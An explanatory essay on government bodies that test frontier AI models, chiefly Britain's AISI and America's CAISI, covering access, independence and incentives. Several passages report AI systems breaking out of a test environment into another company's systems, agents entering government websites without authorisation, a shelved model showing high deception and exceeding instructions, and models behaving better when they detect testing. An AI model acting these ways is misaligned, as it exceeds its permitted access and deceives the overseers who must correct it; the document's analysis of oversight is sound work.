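# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models: Independent Public Review as a Check on AI Companies

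## What does it mean for a government to check an AI company's work?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and until 2023 they did most of the testing themselves. Several governments have since set up offices to do some of it. Their staff test new models, often in the days or weeks before release, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under most of these arrangements, the company can release the model whatever the testers find.

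The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so an unchanged model drops out as others improve. For a tester, "general-purpose" is the harder part of the definition. An inspector can check whether a car or a drug is safe for its intended use. But a model that writes software for a bank can also help write malware, and nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what it can do.

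### A model's life, and where an outsider could look

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer, and alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other software to a model such as GPT-5. In the fifth stage they deploy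 the system, and in the sixth they monitor and update it while it is in use.

An outsider could look in while training is still under way. Developers save copies of a model as they go, which they call checkpoints. One suggestion in the AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is to test a model as soon as it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, even in mid-training. (The institute is a British government body, founded in 2023, that now bears the name AI Security Institute; AISI for short.)

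A company's staff often use a new model internally well before its release, and outsiders seldom learn much about how they use it. An exception came in February and March 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

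Far more often, outsiders have tested models at the end of development. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders tended to receive the final checkpoint shortly before the public did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

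Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, but the company's protections may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. The product also keeps changing. AISI's list of changes that might justify a new test includes adding web search, accepting longer documents, and letting customers train the model further. A discovery by someone else, such as a new way around the protections, can also make an old result obsolete. Yet Brundage and colleagues, in their survey of practice up to December 2025, found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside testers a chance to re-examine them.

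These stages fit AI agents less well. An agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and use, and tests before deployment are a poor guide to how agents will behave afterwards.

### The words testers use

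An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. A simple example is an exam in which AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% (AI Safety Institute, 2024). An exam like this measures only ability, so testing how a model behaves, such as whether it would deceive its user, requires a different kind of evaluation.

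A model's safeguards are the training that teaches it to refuse certain requests, the filters that block dangerous text, and the monitoring that catches misuse. Developers layer several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Safeguards complicate testing because a model that refuses to explain a nerve agent may still be capable of explaining it. Testers therefore often ask for two versions of the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company supplied the final checkpoint and a variant it described as "railfree".

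In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries and look for weaknesses in a model. They may try to trick it into giving harmful help, or test how far it can get them towards a forbidden goal. The work is slow and depends on their skill.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. Testers reword their prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on the kind of task at hand, bypass its safeguards, or give it software tools. This matters because a low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not try hard enough. AISI's staff conceded in *Early lessons* that they had "a long way to go" before their results would approach what a determined user could achieve. A model will also look more capable than it is if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

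A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests run on it and the remaining risks. Companies often mention outside testers in system cards, but not always by name, and they often leave out how the tests worked.

### Who holds the evidence, and who decides

People use "testing", "auditing" and "oversight" almost interchangeably for four different arrangements. Asking who has the evidence and who can stop a release helps distinguish them.

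In the simplest arrangement, a company tests its own model and reports the results. It holds all the evidence, chooses what to publish in the system card, and decides whether to release the model. Readers have little means of checking the report. This was normal when the British government set up its AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

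An outsider, such as a government institute or a body like METR, may instead get access to the model and run its own evaluations. The company still holds the model, the training records and the results of its internal tests, and it still decides what to release. AISI's staff wrote in 2024 that their institute "is not a regulator but provides a secondary check". It does not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for what companies release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangement somewhat differently, presenting outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and protections, or to add evidence for them. That is a narrower job than looking for whatever the company may have missed, although OpenAI also mentions protection against blind spots.

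Auditing the company is a larger undertaking, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures something. An audit may involve both. An auditor can learn things that prompting a model would never reveal, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, or what managers did the last time the model misbehaved. The auditor sees this evidence, but the company usually keeps custody of it. The company also still decides whether to release the model, though customers, insurers and regulators may act on the auditor's findings.

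In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Companies have since moved some way towards it. In September 2026 several promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will look more directly at the models, sending six people for four months to follow them through training, evaluation and internal use. Both arrangements may fall short of what the companies promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be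 enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered.

Finally, a state may require a company to get a license before it releases a model. The company must then provide enough evidence to satisfy the authority. Most countries treat medicines this way. The United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold after one drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. The United States took steps toward licensing AI in 2026, after Executive Order 14409.

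A government body can test AI models without having power over their release, as AISI does. A licensing authority could instead rule on a model from the company's own results without running any tests, much as drug regulators rely on trials that manufacturers pay for. Knowing that a government "reviews" AI models is therefore not very informative without knowing whether it tests them, decides on their release, or both.

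### "Independent" and "public"

Companies and governments both like to call their testers independent. The word has at least four meanings, and a tester can be independent in some of these senses but not others.

Money is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor who relies on a client's fees has a reason to please the client, even if no payment depends on the result, because next year's contract might. Ethics rules in accounting typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, since there are so few frontier companies. A government institute largely avoids this problem because it is publicly funded.

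Even a government institute sees only what the company agrees to show, unless a law gives it the power to demand more. Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send in prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest, including the internal activity behind an answer, and lets the tester retrain the model. Testers also need information about how the company built the model, and enough time to use it. Too little of any of these raises the chance that they will miss a dangerous ability, and an agency that can only request more has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

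The choice of tests also matters, because a tester who only reruns the company's evaluations can catch errors in them but will miss whatever they leave out. AISI's staff consider the freedom to choose which risks to examine part of what makes outside testing legitimate. Brundage and colleagues would go further and prevent the company from observing the tests at all, so that it cannot train its next model to pass them.

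Testers also differ in how free they are to publish. METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. That is a serious limit, but readers who know about it can take it into account. Apollo Research made such disclosure a condition of its pilot, and reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the terms and limitations of its work.

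"Public" can mean either that a public body does the testing or that the public can read the results. AISI is public in the first sense and only partly in the second. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests, and it aims to publish a selection of results, leaving out anything proprietary or sensitive for national security. METR is a private organisation that publishes reports anyone can read. The two senses can also conflict. One of the British government's main arguments for a state institute was that only governments can run tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons and threats, but the results of such tests are hard to publish.

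### How the practice began

Before 2023, outside testing of frontier models was rare, and no state had a body devoted to it. The success of ChatGPT changed the politics. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries signed the summit's general declaration, including the United States and China.

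A smaller group reached the agreement on testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union, ten countries (China is not among them) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment. Governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which would allow them to leave the evaluations to others, and developers kept their own duty to test. The text gave no one the power to block a model, but the UK government presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for the safety of these models.

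Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a task force it had set up earlier that year. By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers, too few to evaluate every model that companies released. So they picked the models that seemed most likely to be dangerous, judging partly by how much computing power was used to train them. The United States founded its own institute within the Commerce Department, and the two signed a memorandum and began testing models together. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

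## Why is a company's own testing not enough?

Frontier companies test their models at length, and in 2026 two of them held a model back because of what they knew about it. The case for a public check therefore needs more than a suspicion that companies are careless. Most of the arguments its supporters make are reasons to let an outsider test the models. The argument about who may accept a risk on the public's behalf goes further and supports letting a public body make that decision.

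### Who pays for a missed flaw

Suppose a company is deciding whether to run one more test before releasing a model. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a harmful flaw the test would catch, *H* the harm the flaw would do, *s* the share of that harm the company would bear (through lawsuits, fines and lost customers), and *c* the cost of the test, including any delay. On average the test prevents *p·H* of harm, so society as a whole gains if *p·H* > *c*, but the company has a financial reason to run it only if *s·p·H* > *c*.

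In a purely illustrative case, a $50 million test (*c*) has a 1% chance (*p*) of preventing $10 billion in harm (*H*), and the company would bear 20% of that harm (*s* = 0.2). The test prevents $100 million of harm on average, but only $20 million of that would have fallen on the company. A company that counted only money would not run the test, even though it is worth twice its cost to society. The company would have to bear at least half the harm for the test to pay for itself. No one knows the true values for a real model, but whenever the cost lies between *s·p·H* and *p·H*, here $20 million and $100 million, the test is worth running for the public but not for the company.

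A company's interests probably diverge most from the public's when the potential harm is largest, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a $500 billion company caused a $5 trillion disaster, it could bear at most a tenth of the damage, however strict the liability law.

Testing for problems and fixing them also take a lot of money, time and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and describes "great cost and delays" from tighter security. These burdens come from safeguards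 as well as testing, but a company that looks harder for problems should expect to spend time and money fixing them.

Delaying a model's release also hurts the company more than its customers, who can buy from a rival. But if the delayed model is much better than anything on sale, the people who would have used it lose benefits that don't appear in the company's accounts, and a public body that ignored their loss would test too much.

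Companies' written policies give some idea of how strictly they have committed to limiting themselves. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low only partly because the field is young, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

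Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This is partly reasonable, because one company's restraint achieves less if a similarly dangerous system is already available. But if every company reasons this way, they can all end up lowering their safeguards to match the least careful one.

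Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their results are weaker evidence of what companies do than of how much they have left open to decide later, when a delay would be most expensive.

### Companies have held models back anyway

The best reply to the argument from incentives is that companies sometimes do what it predicts they will avoid.

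In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in its system card. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution, whereas Anthropic could point to a specific danger. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction, according to *Section 1* of an online summary of the system card.

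In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, a bad time to lose a flagship product.

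Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, doubts some people's claim that such announcements are advertising for how powerful the models are, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Users were also promising to switch to Anthropic. Both companies seem to have given up something valuable, and a crude version of the incentive argument, that no company ever puts safety before revenue, seems wrong.

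The numerical version of the argument is stronger. Before testing, the company in the example faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm, and its own expected loss is $20 million. Once a test finds the flaw, the harm may be close to certain if the model is released, which raises the company's expected loss to nearly $2 billion. Holding the model back then makes financial sense unless the delay costs more than that. The calculation therefore predicts that companies will look for flaws less thoroughly than they should, but not that they will release models they know to be dangerous, so a company shelving a model does not disprove it.

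Outside pressure may also deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's decision to delay its model, though no public evidence settles how much. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced the delay. A company under that much scrutiny expects to bear a larger share of any harm.

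Both decisions covered only public release. Anthropic's risk report describes Mythos Preview as "used heavily within Anthropic", including for coding and generating data. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the version it shelved. Outsiders also learn about the models a company withholds, but they can't tell which released models it should have withheld until something goes wrong.

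### Two testers can miss the same flaw

Even a company with perfect incentives will overlook things. How much a second tester helps depends on whether it overlooks the same ones.

Suppose that out of 100 serious flaws, the company's tests miss 20 and an outsider's tests miss 30. If their errors are independent, the outsider misses 30% of the 20 that the company missed, so 6 flaws get past both. But some flaws are hard for everybody to find. If the outsider misses 70% of what the company missed, 14 get through. If it misses all of them, 20 get through, and the second round of testing catches nothing new. The outsider's overall miss rate is 30% in every case.

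A less accurate tester can therefore be more useful. Suppose a second outsider misses 60 of the 100 flaws, twice as many as the first, but only 8 of the 20 that the company missed. Then 8 flaws get past both the company and the outsider, compared with 14 when the outsider was more accurate but made errors similar to the company's. A government deciding how to spend its testing budget should therefore ask what the company is likely to have missed, and it needs its own tests to find those flaws.

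Rerunning public benchmarks is a poor way to do that. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it was given from Cybench, a public collection of hacking exercises, according to *Section 3* of the same online summary. An outsider who ran Cybench again could confirm the score but would not learn the limits of the model's abilities. Outside testers could learn more by looking where companies have hardly tried. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve safety frameworks scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks, because the companies concentrate on a few categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

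A government's new tests can still share some errors with the company's own. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, both testers may be misled. Both can also miss the same ability if they elicit it poorly.

A second team inside the company, kept apart from the first, would help, but less than outside testing would. Both teams would answer to the same executives, and the company would have the same reason to underfund the second as the first. The advantage of a second internal team is that the company would not have to hand a valuable model to outsiders.

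A more serious problem is that a second tester also raises false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 5 of every 100 sound models, their errors are independent, and either can hold up a release, almost 10 sound models in 100 will be delayed. A false alarm takes up some of the company's time and embarrasses it when the outside tester can only report its findings, but may do much more harm when the tester can block a release. A power to block therefore requires more accurate tests than a power to advise.

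### What governments know about weapons and attacks

Some tests need a grader who already knows the right answer. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but it may be unable to tell a working design from a plausible mistake, because the details that distinguish the two are secret. Asking outside physicists to work out those details would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. Governments employ people who already know them, and also have intelligence on which groups are trying to get such weapons and where those groups are stuck. That intelligence helps show whether a model's answer would make a practical difference.

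Governments could close part of the gap in a company's own testing by sharing what they know, without running a full testing programme. They could give security clearances to a few of the company's staff, but that would spread secrets more widely. They could also write the questions and mark the answers while the company runs the model. Officials would then still be doing much of the testing, and they would depend on the company to have pushed the model as hard as a real attacker would.

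The government's advantage in cybersecurity may be shrinking. Intelligence agencies have long collected software flaws that nobody else knew about. A company whose model can find thousands of them in a few weeks may now know of flaws that the agencies don't.

Secret knowledge also helps little with many of the problems that worry companies most. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions, and no classified archive contains a method for measuring either. The argument from secret knowledge is strong for nuclear weapons, fairly strong for biological and chemical ones, and weak for a model's general conduct, so it supports a specialised public tester more than a general one.

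### Comparing rival companies

A company can examine its own unreleased models, but it normally sees a competitor's models only after release, with the safeguards switched on. The competitor's system card offers limited help because companies choose different tests and put different amounts of effort into drawing out a model's capabilities. A single tester with access to both companies' models can give them the same tasks, tools and time limit.

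The clause in OpenAI's framework about rivals depends on whether a competitor has "comparable safeguards." That is a factual question, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer. A tester that had examined both systems could answer it with better evidence. Shared testing may also make companies more willing to delay a release. They are reluctant to wait partly because they fear a rival won't, and that fear may ease if they know everyone's models face the same examination.

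Private organisations can test models and companies can set common standards themselves, but when participation is voluntary, the company with the most to hide can stay out. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered internal models from four companies that agreed to take part. OpenAI intends to work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". A government institute that depends on voluntary access has the same weakness, so a public tester solves this problem only if it has the power to require participation.

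An official ranking would, however, give companies one more reason to train their models for the tests.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even flawless tests, run by a company with no commercial motive, cannot determine whether a model's risks are worth taking. The company might find that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe, alongside large benefits for medicine and science. Many of the people who would be harmed never used the model, and they have no say in whether the company takes that chance.

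Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right choice about GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves credit for it. But he calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such choices, because OpenAI's competitors may choose differently next time.

Companies already make these judgements, mostly without stating them. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their frameworks use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider can hardly tell when a company has exceeded its own limit. A company may also make these decisions alone. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that an earlier Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model with the right tools can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person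 guiding each step. OpenAI had defined the level, judged that the model met it, and specified the safeguards for release, and the model was on the market by the end of the month.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to change companies' incentives and to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI does not defend companies testing their own models as a permanent arrangement.

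A good objection is that a legislature can represent the public without having anyone review each model. It could make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave the decisions to them, as it does for most products. In the earlier calculation, this raises *s*. It would work reasonably well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for catastrophes that cost more than the company could pay.

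Government agencies may also be less accountable in practice than in theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of American agencies, and predicts more partisan influence over them. It proposes that accredited private auditors do the testing under federal oversight. In addition, people all over the world live with the risks of a model that an American agency approves, and most of them cannot vote in American elections. Still, officials must answer to courts, legislators and voters in ways that a company's executives need not. If officials also publish the standard they apply, others can at least judge whether they kept to it.

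Whatever its force, this argument does little for an institute that can only test and advise.

### Drugs, banks and aircraft

Advocates of outside review often point to other industries. The Federation of American Scientists cites cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, and says that AI safety claims, by contrast, rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. This overstates the contrast, because AISI has been testing frontier models since 2024. The review systems in other industries have also had some bad failures.

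The US Food and Drug Administration's most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The sedative was already on sale in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in 1960. The law then allowed the company to start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere established that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey was able to stop the drug without running her own experiments because she read the company's evidence sceptically, had no stake in sales, and could withhold consent.

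Drugs are easier to judge than models. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a trial can measure how often it harms patients like those who will later take it. A general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, and some of its worst effects would come from people working hard to cause them, which no trial can measure the frequency of. Time is also a problem, because the US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months, and a model that waited that long would be close to falling behind the frontier.

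Bank supervision is a better model for access and comparison. American examiners can demand a bank's internal records, and the largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. In 2009 regulators tested how the 19 largest bank holding companies would fare in the same hypothetical recession and published the results for each. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Investors could trust the comparison more than the banks' own assurances, because every bank had faced the same scenario.

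Bank examiners may find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. Supervisors can also require banks to hold extra capital, which absorbs many kinds of losses, including some that nobody foresaw. AI has no close equivalent, because no reserve a company holds could undo the release of a weapon design.

Aircraft certification shows the risk of a public check that relies too heavily on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees, who are still paid by the manufacturer, do parts of its certification work on its behalf. Much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX went through this system.

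The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail much further, but still allowed it to act on a single sensor. Some of the officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change and agreed that the manuals did not need to mention MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

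Delegation left the regulator with a fragmented picture of a safety-critical system and dependent on Boeing to point out what had changed. It was not the only cause, since Boeing also misled officials directly. The regulator then made a serious error after the first crash. Its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the regulator let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash. Congress tightened control over the delegated staff in 2020.

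An AI regulator that approved models based on company-run tests would be open to the same kind of failure, particularly if a company changed a model after the tests and nobody told the regulator. The comparison is weaker on the engineering, because aircraft designers know how often many components fail and can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, while AI developers have no such figures for how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that a structured argument for a model's safety is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. An expert with the full design of MCAS could have seen that it relied on one sensor, but could not tell what an AI model will do by inspecting all of its weights.

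Investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards also helped make aviation safe. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can count on learning this way, because some possible harms are irreversible or global. If they are right, AI testers have to find the worst flaws before the first accident, with less engineering knowledge than aircraft inspectors and much less time than drug reviewers.

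## Which public bodies test frontier models?

About a dozen governments have set up an AI safety institute or a similar body. Only two, one British and one American, have an established record of testing the leading companies' models before release, and both rely on the companies to hand the models over. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers but is mainly a regulator. Most of the others do research, write guidance, or test models that anyone can download.

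### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to the task force that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth later became the institute's chair. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it wanted to test.

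AISI found it harder to get access to models than to hire staff. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing before deployment, but two months later Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given it access to their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models without the institute testing them. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through separate checks in every country. Their practical objections had some merit, because the promises had not specified how early the testers would get a model,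 or which version.

Access improved later in 2024 without any change in the law. AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Companies probably became more willing to give access partly because the tests could find vulnerabilities before hackers did. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of them.

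When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in February 2025, he said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Hogarth played down the change, saying in the announcement, republished by the trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established*, that the focus "from the start has been on security". The institute's later work suggests that he was largely right, but also that "security" is too narrow a word for it. Since the renaming, its researchers have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, and how much AI raises productivity at work.

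Most testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) concerns cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the strength of companies' safeguards. AISI also examines whether models would sabotage safety research, and its staff attack the internal monitors that companies use to watch their models. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's figure of £360 million in government backing presumably covers several years. The latest Budget provides another £500 million, but AISI will get only part of it. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the money is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

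In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed AISI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) describes AISI as answering to a new unit around the prime minister, and warns that the reorganisation split AI policy among so many departments that no one may be in control of it. AISI may have done better than most from the changes, since it is now closer to the prime minister, who can call the head of a company directly.

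That closeness did not protect AISI's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. The White House then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could share models with Britain again (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which AISI had no legal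 means of shortening.

The next day the British government announced measures on AI risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirms that AISI was again evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies officials usually plan for. Ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover the loss of control over AI systems, and look at ways to report near misses. They would also extend two pilot projects in which frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. AISI published a first list of technical practices it wants developers to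 improve, as a start on international standards.

The package gave AISI more work but no right to access a model. In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had gone unenforced. The comparison is less flattering to AISI than he may have intended, since Parliament gave those inspectors the power to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

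### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement and technical standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created after a 2023 executive order on AI.

In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. That November the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings in specialists from other parts of government, including the Defense and Energy Departments. This partly makes up for the institute's small size and gives it access to expertise that few people at a standards agency have, such as the Energy Department laboratories'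 knowledge of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its instructions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign models for hidden flaws, and defend American companies against what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that many expected a shift from safety to speeding up AI, but the testing continued.

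On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, with updates. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing is a notable extension, because the 2025 instructions had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

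NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The announcement gives this figure after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so it does not mean that CAISI had tested 40 models before release. CAISI has published reports on only some of these evaluations, including one on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

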